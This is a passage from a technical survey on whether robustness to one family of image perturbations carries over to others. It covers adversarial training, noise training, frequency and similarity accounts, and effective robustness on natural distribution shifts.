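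Even with matched ranges, doubling the strength of one distortion may add more difficulty than doubling the strength of another. So the team drew only conclusions that would hold however the strength scales were stretched. One was that training against elastic deformation at strengths of 4 and above generally raised accuracy against deformations that strong, but lowered it against every attack of the other four types. Relabeling the strengths can't turn a loss at every strength into a gain. The team was not confident that its program had found the worst deformations, so the networks may be less robust to elastic deformation than they seemed, but this wouldn't explain the lower accuracy against the other types.

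Training against $\ell_2$ changes carried over better than training against $\ell_\infty$ changes. It gave slightly lower accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others.

The follow-up put the families on a common scale by comparing each network with specialists. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, a network's score is

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the network under } A \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy at } \varepsilon_k \text{ after training against } A}.$$

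Suppose a network averages 60% accuracy against one attack and 30% against another, while specialists trained against each attack average 90% and 35%. As a percentage of the specialists' accuracy, the network scores 67 and 86. It is therefore closer to what is achievable on the second attack, even though its accuracy there is lower.

The table gives some of the results. Its last column averages the scores on six attacks that none of these networks was trained against: $\ell_1$, elastic, JPEG, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a striped noise.

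| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Average score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, strength 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, strength 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, strength 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ at 16 and $\ell_2$ at 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Some robustness did transfer. Training against $\ell_2$ alone raised the average on unseen attacks from 14.0 to 50.7 and helped substantially against all except fog. But specialists score above 80, and training against a second family as well doubled the computation for a gain of 0.2.

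Raising the strength of $\ell_\infty$ training from 4 to 32 improved the $\ell_\infty$ score by 16 points but lowered the average score on unseen attacks by more than 10 points. A tester who ran only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have recommended the stronger training.

Matching the strength of perturbations is also a problem in tests of moral verdicts. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, shifts in point of view flipped more verdicts than trivial edits did. Language models may be especially sensitive to point of view, or the shift may simply be a bigger change. Separating the two explanations would require a common scale of strength for edits to a story, and there is no obvious one.

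### The cost of training against several families

Besides proving their theorems, Tramèr and Boneh measured the loss of robustness in real networks. They trained single networks against several families of perturbations and compared them with networks trained against only one. The networks trained against several families usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes had 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only against $\ell_1$ changes had 66.2% against those. A network trained against both had 65.7% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes and 62.5% against $\ell_1$ changes. Its accuracy was 61.1% when the adversary could choose the more harmful kind of change for each picture.

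By these figures, about 98% of the pictures that survived the $\ell_1$ attack also survived the $\ell_\infty$ attack (61.1 out of 62.5). If the two outcomes were unrelated, the share would be about 66%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. A test set with many such pictures could therefore make robustness seem to transfer more than it does.

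Accuracy fell much more on handwritten digits. Networks trained against only $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ changes had accuracies of 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% against their own kind, while the best network trained against all three had about 52% when an attacker could choose any of them. This was partly due to a training flaw called gradient masking. Attack programs usually calculate which small change would increase the network's error fastest, and then make it. Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these pictures are zero, so changing one slightly has no effect, and the program can't calculate which change to make. A large enough change to a few pixels would still cross the threshold, but the program doesn't find it.

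Gradient masking can make robustness appear to transfer when it hasn't. Maini and colleagues trained a digit classifier against $\ell_\infty$ changes only, then attacked it with $\ell_2$ changes. Against a program that follows the gradient, its accuracy was 68.8%, almost the same as the 69.2% of a classifier trained against $\ell_2$ changes. Its accuracy fell to 18.2% against a program that searches by trial and error along the boundary between labels. The network was as vulnerable to $\ell_2$ changes as before, but the gradient-following program had failed to find the ones that fooled it.

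This makes another of their results hard to interpret. They trained a digit classifier against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes but not $\ell_2$, and its accuracy against $\ell_2$ changes was only 2 points lower than that of a network trained on all three. This may be real transfer, but they report the result only for a gradient-following attack, on the same digits where such attacks had already missed many adversarial examples.

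### Preparing for families nobody has listed

Training against every family of distortions is impossible because people can always invent another. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 networks with existing defenses against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. None of the networks had trained on all nine types. As in the follow-up by Kang's team, they divided each network's accuracy by that of a specialist.

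The best average score was 67.76 out of 100. With each network scored on its worst attack, the best result was 3.30, and every network did worse than random guessing. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mostly because of elastic attacks.

Another approach is to generate a wide variety of distortions without choosing their types in advance. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) used networks that turn one picture into another, such as those that sharpen or compress images. They adjusted the networks' internal settings so that the classifier would mislabel the outputs, and trained the classifier on these images, which had odd color shifts and artifacts. Combined with earlier methods, this training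 reduced the average error on common corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures to 7.83%, compared with 8.11% for the best earlier method.

Calian and colleagues also report an error of 23.51% for perceptual adversarial training, which limits alterations by an estimate of how different they look to people. That method had done well against five diverse attacks, so doing well against several adversarial families did not make it do well on blur and fog. They also proved that an idealized version of their method learns to handle unseen corruptions if the training alterations cover those corruptions and leave the correct labels unchanged. The proof therefore assumes the relation between tested and untested families that a claim of transfer requires.

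Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is often hard to train a network from scratch to be robust across attack types, and that developers commonly fine-tune an existing network instead. Some methods pick an attack type at random at each training step, or favor the types on which the network is weakest. Others compute every attack at every step, which takes a lot of computation when there are many attacks. *TaFD* (2026) proposed a defense against heterogeneous attacks, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) addressed the related problem of attacks that vary in strength.

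### Networks with more experience

Training experiments can establish cause. The 2018 networks shared a design and started from random settings, so if two of them trained for equally long and one is more than 50 percentage points better on uniform noise, the difference in their training images is almost certainly the reason. The team trained one network per condition, so luck could explain small differences, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between 14% and 70%.

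It is much less clear that the result extends to large models with broader training. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment with the same 16 categories in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. They used 22 obfuscations, which are ways of disguising a picture to get it past a content filter, such as covering it with colored patterns or pasting it into another scene. Networks could train on 19 of them, and the other three were only for testing.

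Even small networks learned to handle the 19 training obfuscations, but this had limited benefit on the three held-out ones. Adding training obfuscations one by one changed held-out accuracy little, except for jumps when a new one happened to help with one of the held-out three. Adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ changes lowered accuracy on the held-out obfuscations.

But several large models that had trained on none of the obfuscations clearly beat a 200-layer network trained on all 19. Many of these models had first trained on a much larger set of images. They also differed from the 200-layer network in design and size, so the comparison doesn't show why they did better. When Stimberg and colleagues trained one of the newer designs with and without the larger set, the set made little difference.

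Models trained on pictures from the web may have already seen the kinds of distortion used to test them. One such model, CLIP, did better than a comparable conventional model on the obfuscation that pastes a picture into another scene, though slightly worse on the other two. Stimberg and colleagues think CLIP probably did better on that one because its training data contained similar pictures. If so, its success there is not evidence of transfer, because the obfuscation was not new to it.

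## What predicts whether robustness carries over

Despite the failures described in the last section, training a classifier on noise sometimes also helps it with blur, frost and compression. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and trained it further with noise added to some of the pictures. They trained one version with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution, and another with speckle noise, whose shifts are larger for brighter pixels.

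The table gives their percent accuracy on Hendrycks and Dietterich's fifteen corruptions, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for a ResNet-50 that another team trained adversarially.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Speckle noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 55 | 21 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 58 | 19 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 49 | 12 |
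| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 | 21 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 32 | 31 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 36 | 31 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 34 | 24 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 41 | 26 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 46 | 6 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 | 51 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 | 8 |
| Elastic deformation | 45 | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 58 | 56 |
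| Average of all fifteen | 39 | 49 | 46 | 29 |
| Average without the three noises | 42 | 47 | 45 | 32 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points on nine of the twelve corruptions that aren't noise. Robustness to Gaussian noise also carried over almost completely to the other types of noise. Accuracy on impulse noise, a color version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57%, about the same as on Gaussian noise. In contrast, Geirhos and colleagues' networks had scored close to chance on any noise they hadn't been trained on.

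The overall average overstates the transfer to other kinds of corruption because it includes the noise corruptions. It rose by 10 points, but by only 5 when those are excluded. Accuracy on brightness and contrast didn't improve, and accuracy on fog fell by 2 points.

Several differences could explain why this worked when the earlier training failed. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos's team used far more severe noise. Their own networks also started from a trained state, and unaltered pictures made up half of every batch. Rusak's team got worse results when they trained from random settings. They didn't vary these differences one at a time in Geirhos's setup, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

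The strength of the noise mattered too, with the best standard deviation at about 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Mixing several weaker strengths gave 45.2% accuracy on the corruptions that aren't noise, compared with 47.1% for the single best strength. The team picked that strength by comparing accuracy on these same corruptions, so the corruptions weren't strictly held out, which would require keeping them out of the design as well as the training. Still, I doubt that tuning one number could produce an 11-point gain on glass blur.

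A good explanation has to account for the whole Gaussian column, including why noise training helps with JPEG compression and does nothing for contrast.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, much as a chord is a sum of notes. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry edges, fur and grain. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern. In photographs, the low-frequency patterns are much stronger.

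Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed that these frequencies explain many of the gains and losses. To find a corruption's frequencies, they subtracted the original picture from the corrupted one and applied the Fourier transform to the difference. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it contains a lot of fine detail compared with a photograph, while fog mostly adds coarse patterns.

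Contrast takes a little algebra. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel toward the picture's average brightness $m$. If a share $c$ of the contrast remains, then

$$C(X) - X = m + c(X - m) - X = -(1-c)(X - m).$$

The difference is a faint negative of the picture itself, so it is mostly coarse, as the picture is. (But lowering the contrast shrinks every pattern by the same proportion, so it weakens fine detail as well.)

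The team then measured which frequencies each network is sensitive to. They chose one striped pattern $U_{i,j}$, where $i$ and $j$ give its frequency in the two directions, and added it to a picture at a fixed size $v$:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. They did this for many pictures and recorded the error rate. Repeating the test for every pattern gives a grid of error rates, which they colored in as a map with the coarsest patterns at the center.

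On CIFAR-10, the network with ordinary training made many errors under perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both made networks much more robust to fine patterns but slightly less robust to the coarsest ones. This suggests that a network trained on noise learns to rely on coarse patterns because noise obscures fine detail. That reliance helps when a corruption damages fine detail, as pixelation does, and hurts when it disturbs the coarse patterns.

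The accuracy figures mostly fit this explanation. Gaussian noise training raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% and on pixelation from 73% to 90%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 72% and on contrast from 82% to 57%. In earlier experiments that Yin and colleagues set out to explain, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. The adversarially trained network in the table above scored even lower, at 6% on fog and 8% on contrast.

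They also tested the idea more directly by filtering a network's input to let through only the coarser patterns. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur, but fell by 8 points on fog and 13 on contrast. This is good evidence that frequency matters, since the filter changes nothing else about the input.

### Noise with the frequencies of fog

Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog can make a network less robust to fog, so frequency is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues made such noise by giving each striped pattern a random strength, typically as large as its strength in the fog corruption. Training on it lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest. The network's map did show better robustness to coarse patterns added one at a time.

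The suggested reason is that most of a photograph's signal strength is in its coarse patterns, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than coarse patterns.

Another possible reason is that the frequency profile records how strong each pattern is but not how the patterns line up. They form smooth, cloudy shapes in fog but line up at random in the matched noise. The fog corruption also washes out the underlying picture, which added noise doesn't do. If training on the noise made the network depend more on fine detail, fog would weaken the detail it depended on. This is a guess, but it would explain how the network got better at handling coarse patterns and worse at handling fog.

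Robustness to one coarse change can carry over to coarse changes of a different sort. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast. The network became more robust to fog, frost and changes in brightness, and did no worse on ordinary images. It also improved on some kinds of noise, which the frequency account doesn't predict, and got worse on blur.

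Relying on coarse patterns doesn't always hurt performance on fog and contrast. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) controlled how much a network relies on each frequency without altering the training pictures. They calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's loss, split the result into frequencies, and penalized the network during training for sensitivity to the finer ones.

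On 25 ImageNet classes, the network that relied on coarse patterns got 46.7% accuracy on fog and 46.6% on contrast, compared with 44.6% and 40.9% after ordinary training. Gaussian noise training gave 35.0% and 27.1%, and adversarial training gave 13.7% and 18.5%. The benefit on fog isn't reliable, because with a weaker penalty accuracy was about a point below ordinary training. But noise and adversarial training lowered accuracy far more than that, so a preference for coarse patterns can't be the only cause of their losses.

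Frequency also does poorly as a general predictor. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They measured how well each network classified images with only coarse or only fine patterns, how much it relied on shape rather than texture, and the frequency band in which noise disrupted it most. None of these measures predicted performance across all the tests, and the relationships often differed between adversarially trained networks and the rest.

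### Measuring similarity

Another idea is that training helps with a corruption when some training pictures happen to look like it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on pictures made by overlaying randomly altered copies of the same photograph. The networks did much better on motion blur when the alterations moved or reshaped the copies, although none had trained on blur. They did no better when the alterations only changed colors. Overlaying shifted copies of a photograph makes it look blurred, so the networks had in effect trained on something close to blur.

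To measure this kind of similarity, they used a classifier with ordinary training. Just before it picks a label, the classifier reduces a picture $x$ to a list of numbers $\hat{f}(x)$, its features. An alteration $t$ changes these numbers, and averaging the change over a set of pictures gives the alteration's typical effect:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)].$$

Two alterations are similar if they move the features in about the same direction by about the same amount. The *minimal sample distance* between a training scheme and a corruption is then

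$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the training scheme and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The distance is small if even one of the 100,000 has nearly the same effect as the corruption.

A single close match can matter this much because networks can learn a lot from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero. A distance based on the average training alteration would have predicted this error badly, because it would have grown steadily as that share fell.

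For the main test, they took nine simple alterations, five that move or reshape the picture and four that change its colors. Including or leaving out each one gives $2^9 = 512$ training schemes. They trained networks with these schemes and tested them on the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10. For each corruption, they checked whether schemes with a smaller distance also had lower error, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

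The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). It was much lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The team suspects that the features represent brightness poorly, because it is a single property that varies a lot from picture to picture.

Distance seems to be more than a stand-in for variety. A scheme with more alterations does have more chances of a close match, and may also be better training for unrelated reasons, but the matches were specific. Adding solarizing, an alteration that creates bright pixels, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise and had little effect on the distance to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts did the opposite.

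### New corruptions, chosen to be different

If similarity to the test corruptions produces much of the gain, the gain should shrink on dissimilar ones. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and picked the ten whose effects on the features were furthest from those of the original fifteen. They chose the severities so that a network with ordinary training would do about as well on the new set as on the old one. They fixed this selection procedure before looking at how any special training performed.

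The table shows how much each kind of training improved accuracy over ordinary training on ImageNet, in percentage points. Other teams trained the networks in the last two rows, using somewhat different settings.

| Training | Gain on the original fifteen | Gain on the ten dissimilar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Varied alterations tuned for accuracy on ordinary pictures (AutoAugment) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Blends of randomly altered copies (AugMix) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
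| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Noise that a second network adjusts to cause errors | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix plus distortions made by image-processing networks | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain shrank on the new corruptions. Adding noise in patches lost almost all of its benefit, while AugMix, which uses a broader mix of alterations, kept more than half. Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their design or a larger training set, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

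The row with adjusted noise shows results for a later version of the noise training by Rusak and colleagues. Most of its remaining gain came from a few corruptions. Accuracy rose from 31% to 64% on blue noise, which scatters dark pixels over the picture, but fell from 51% to 43% on a checkerboard that hides parts of it. So their noise training carries over mainly to corruptions that have something in common with noise.

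Blue noise is also a problem for the distance measure. The measure placed it far from the original fifteen corruptions, even though it looks a lot like impulse noise and the training carried over to it very well. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a failure of their measure.

### Does similarity explain transfer or restate it?

Explaining transfer by similarity in a network's own features is nearly circular. A network computes its answer from its features, so if two corruptions change those features in the same way, the network will tend to make the same mistakes on both. Calling the corruptions "similar" is then close to saying that networks respond to them in the same way, which is what we wanted to explain.

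A measure by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, is openly circular in this way. They trained one network on corruption $c_1$, another on $c_2$, and tested each on both. Write $G(a \to b)$ for how much training on $a$ improves robustness to $b$, compared with ordinary training. The overlap between the corruptions is

$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{G(c_1 \to c_2)}{G(c_2 \to c_2)} + \frac{G(c_2 \to c_1)}{G(c_1 \to c_1)}\right)\right\}.$$

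Suppose training on noise gives 75% of the robustness gain on blur that training on blur gives, and training on blur gives 25% of the gain on noise that training on noise gives. The overlap is the average of the two, 0.5. It only measures how much robustness carried over, so it can't explain why any did.

Overlap between corruptions can still be useful for prediction. Laugros and colleagues found two corruptions that had no overlap with any of the original fifteen. One paints over the edges of the picture and the other covers a random square. They tested four networks, built by other teams, that do well on the original fifteen. Three of them, including one by Rusak and colleagues, did worse on both new corruptions than a network with ordinary training. The fourth did slightly better on the painted edges and no better on the covered square.

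Minimal sample distance is less circular. Its features come from a network that was never trained on the alterations in question, while the errors come from other networks that were. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that the distance and the errors will be related. Mintun and colleagues also got similar correlations with features from a network of a different design.

They also used the distance to choose training data, keeping only the closest or only the furthest of 100,000 AugMix alterations from the test corruptions. Compared with ordinary AugMix training, training on a small set of the closest ones raised accuracy by about 1 point, and training on the furthest lowered it by about 5 points. This suggests that the distance helps predict accuracy rather than only describing results after the fact.

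I think similarity predicts transfer, and that this is more than a matter of definition. But it only partly explains transfer, because the distance between two corruptions doesn't identify what they have in common. The two networks that supplied the features also learned from the same photographs, so they may share blind spots. Brightness is probably one, since its correlation was even lower with the second network, at 0.08.

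### The shared-features rule

Robustness is likely to carry over between families of perturbations that disturb the same features, where a feature is anything in the input that the system uses to reach its answer. A test is needed to find out which features those are.

Some evidence for the rule comes from inside the networks. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each feature in the first stage of a classifier changes under a corruption, relative to the size of the change to the picture. They kept the steadier half of the features, switched off the rest, and retrained only a final layer on clean pictures. Across fifteen corruptions, the resulting network consistently lost less accuracy than one that kept the less steady half. But they scored steadiness separately for each corruption, and a feature that is steady under noise may change a lot under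 fog. Robustness to both therefore depends on how much the two sets of steady features overlap.

The rule becomes untestable if we can explain every failure to carry over by saying afterwards that the features were different. To avoid this, we have to name the features before running the test. The frequency account specifies them in advance, but its prediction for fog noise was wrong. Minimal sample distance similarly gives predictions in advance, which were right for most corruptions but wrong for brightness and blue noise.

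Robustness may not carry over even between perturbations that affect the same features, because it also depends on how the network copes with the disturbance. A network trained on noise can learn to ignore a feature that the noise makes unreliable and rely more on other features. Perturbations that disturb those other features will then do more damage than before, as happened with the strong feature in Tramèr and Boneh's task.

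Training on many kinds of perturbation makes it more likely that one of them resembles a new one. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise was 90%, compared with 54% after ordinary training, and accuracy on glass blur was 85%, compared with 57%. Both closely resemble other corruptions that were used in training. Accuracy on fog rose by less than 1 point, to 90.6%. A larger gain was possible, because AutoAugment reached 94.6% without training on fog.

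For images, we have several ways to guess which families of perturbations share features, and we can easily check the guesses. We have much less evidence to guide such guesses about moral reflection, because nobody has a list of the features that people's reasoning depends on or an agreed way to measure them.

Even with images, the final test has to use a family of corruptions that played no part in designing the method. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions into one set for development and a dissimilar set for the final test, as researchers usually do with data. For example, Yang and colleagues developed a training method that strengthens steady features and added it to AugMix. The standard error score fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on the original fifteen corruptions but rose slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4, on the ten dissimilar ones.

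## Surveys of many trained image models

The experiments so far compared a few networks trained for the purpose. Researchers can also run the same tests on many existing models and check whether those that do well on one test also do well on another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) did this with 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions. Many of these models had special training against noise, adversarial changes or other perturbations, and the study tested whether this training helped on unaltered pictures.

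A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing pictures, for example by blurring them. A natural shift uses unaltered pictures from a different source. ImageNetV2, for example, consists of new photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. People label ImageNetV2 about as accurately as the original test pictures, but all 78 classifiers with ordinary training did worse on it.

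### Effective robustness

Accuracy on shifted pictures is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that is better at classifying pictures in general will usually be better at classifying shifted ones too. Among the 78 ordinary models, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to these models, which gives the shifted accuracy we should expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it lies above the curve:

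$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one.

Suppose model A gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically get 70% on the shifted test, and those with 90% get 82%, then A has an effective robustness of $+5$ points and B has $-6$, even though B is slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

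Effective robustness isn't enough to make a training method useful, though. Suppose someone made model A by retraining an ordinary network that had scored 86% on the unshifted test and 77% on the shifted one. The retraining moved the network above the curve but lowered its accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy relative robustness. Here it is $75 - 77 = -2$ points, so the original network is still the better choice for classifying shifted pictures.

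Adversarially trained models had nearly the same problem with video. The team scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst among a chosen video frame and the ten frames on either side. Across two video collections, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 and 3.9 points. Their average relative robustness was $-8.5$ and $-0.7$ points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on its worst frames.

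The gain in effective robustness is still a case of partial transfer. It makes sense because neighboring frames look nearly identical, so choosing the worst frame is similar to choosing the worst small change to the pixels, which these models had trained against.

### From altered pictures to unaltered ones

Robustness to synthetic changes only weakly predicted robustness to most natural shifts. The table gives the correlation between effective robustness to each kind of synthetic change and effective robustness to each natural shift, among models with special training or extra data. The last two rows use single video frames, without searching neighboring frames for the worst one.

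| Natural shift | Image corruptions | Adversarial pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The highest of these correlations, 0.61, means that robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 37% of the variation in robustness to the video frames. For ImageNetV2, the figure is about 6%.

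Training on synthetic perturbations sometimes helped. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG compression gained 6.3 points on the YouTube frames, perhaps because online video is heavily compressed, but such gains didn't appear consistently on other shifts. More surprisingly, one adversarially trained network with a modified design gained 5.7 points over its ordinary counterpart on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail, and a painting of a dog often keeps the dog's outline while changing its texture, so both kinds of robustness may depend on some of the same features.

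In the same survey, robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur predicted robustness to ImageNetV2 and similar shifts better than most other synthetic measures did. But models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness to those shifts, so the correlation was not causal. Presumably some other property of the models helped with both. Finding that property requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time, rather than a survey.

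### Choosing corruptions that predict better

The weak correlations might be due to the particular corruptions that people usually test. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used their overlap score to sort 40 corruptions into six categories. Five of these are spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and color distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

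They then tested 21 models on all 40 corruptions. The correlation between models' robustness to two corruptions averaged 0.67 when both were from the same category and only 0.10 when they were from different categories. A model that is robust to one kind of blur is probably robust to another, but we can predict very little from this about its robustness to a change of color.

This suggests that a test should sample every category. Laugros and colleagues generated thousands of random selections of corruptions and measured how well models' robustness to each selection predicted their robustness to five natural shifts. For selections of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when they came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. Selections of 18, with three from each category, reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for Hendrycks and Dietterich's fifteen. Selections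 that favored some categories over others did worse. However, the original fifteen were better at predicting robustness to ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785.

That correlation of 0.857 is hard to reconcile with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and ImageNetV2. The difference probably comes mainly from how robustness is measured. Laugros and colleagues score a model by how many points of accuracy it loses, without subtracting the loss that its ordinary accuracy would predict. They say their models have comparable ordinary accuracy, but the set ranges from a small ResNet-18 to a far larger network trained on extra data. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to lose less on ImageNetV2 and may also lose less on corruptions, which would produce a correlation even if no model were more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

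Corruptions from different categories correlate at only 0.10, which is too low for ordinary accuracy to explain every loss. So the advice to test many different categories is probably sound. But the high correlations don't show that a method that improves robustness to a well-chosen set of corruptions will also improve robustness to natural shifts by more than better accuracy would.

### Does diverse training data help?

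Training on larger and more diverse data was the only intervention in Taori and colleagues' survey that improved effective robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual thousand had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points.

Training on more pictures doesn't seem to be enough to make a network robust. One network trained on 300 million pictures, about 300 times the usual number, had an effective robustness of $-0.23$. Training networks on as little as a thirty-second of the standard ImageNet training set lowered their accuracy but left their effective robustness to ImageNetV2 unchanged, as did removing whole categories.

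CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, brought much larger gains. CLIP models lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12. But CLIP differs from those models in the number and source of its pictures, the use of captions and the training objective, so comparing finished models can't show which difference matters.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated these causes with new experiments. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures that came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, then trained one network on these pictures with captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both followed roughly the same trend as other ImageNet models, so captions alone had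 not made the first network robust. In a second experiment, they turned the captions of 15 million web pictures into labels by searching them for category names, and trained a network on these labels without a language model. It performed about as well as a network trained in the style of CLIP on the same pictures.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness is due almost entirely to the source of its training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let people train on varied images without labeling them by hand. Their finding is much stronger evidence for the value of diverse data than the survey alone.

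Data may not be the only cause. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports controlled comparisons in which a network's design and size, the resolution of its pictures and the choice of labels had substantial effects. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a survey of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, in which the type of image encoder (the part of the model that processes the picture) strongly affected how much blur lowered accuracy.

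It also isn't clear what diverse data does for a model. It might teach the model to recognize objects despite changes it hasn't seen. Or it might only show the model more kinds of changes during training, as Stimberg and colleagues suspected when CLIP did well on pictures pasted into other scenes.

### Distortions nobody has seen before

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two explanations in *LAION-C* by inventing distortions that are rare even on the web. The name refers to LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web pictures that many models train on. The team searched LAION for the names of the old corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression.

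Their six new distortions are deliberately artificial:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of about the same average color.
- *Glitched* shifts blocks of the picture sideways and pulls its color channels apart.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture with short, slanted strokes.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- *Stickers* covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.
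- *Luminance checkerboard* makes alternating squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the pictures fall into 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair.

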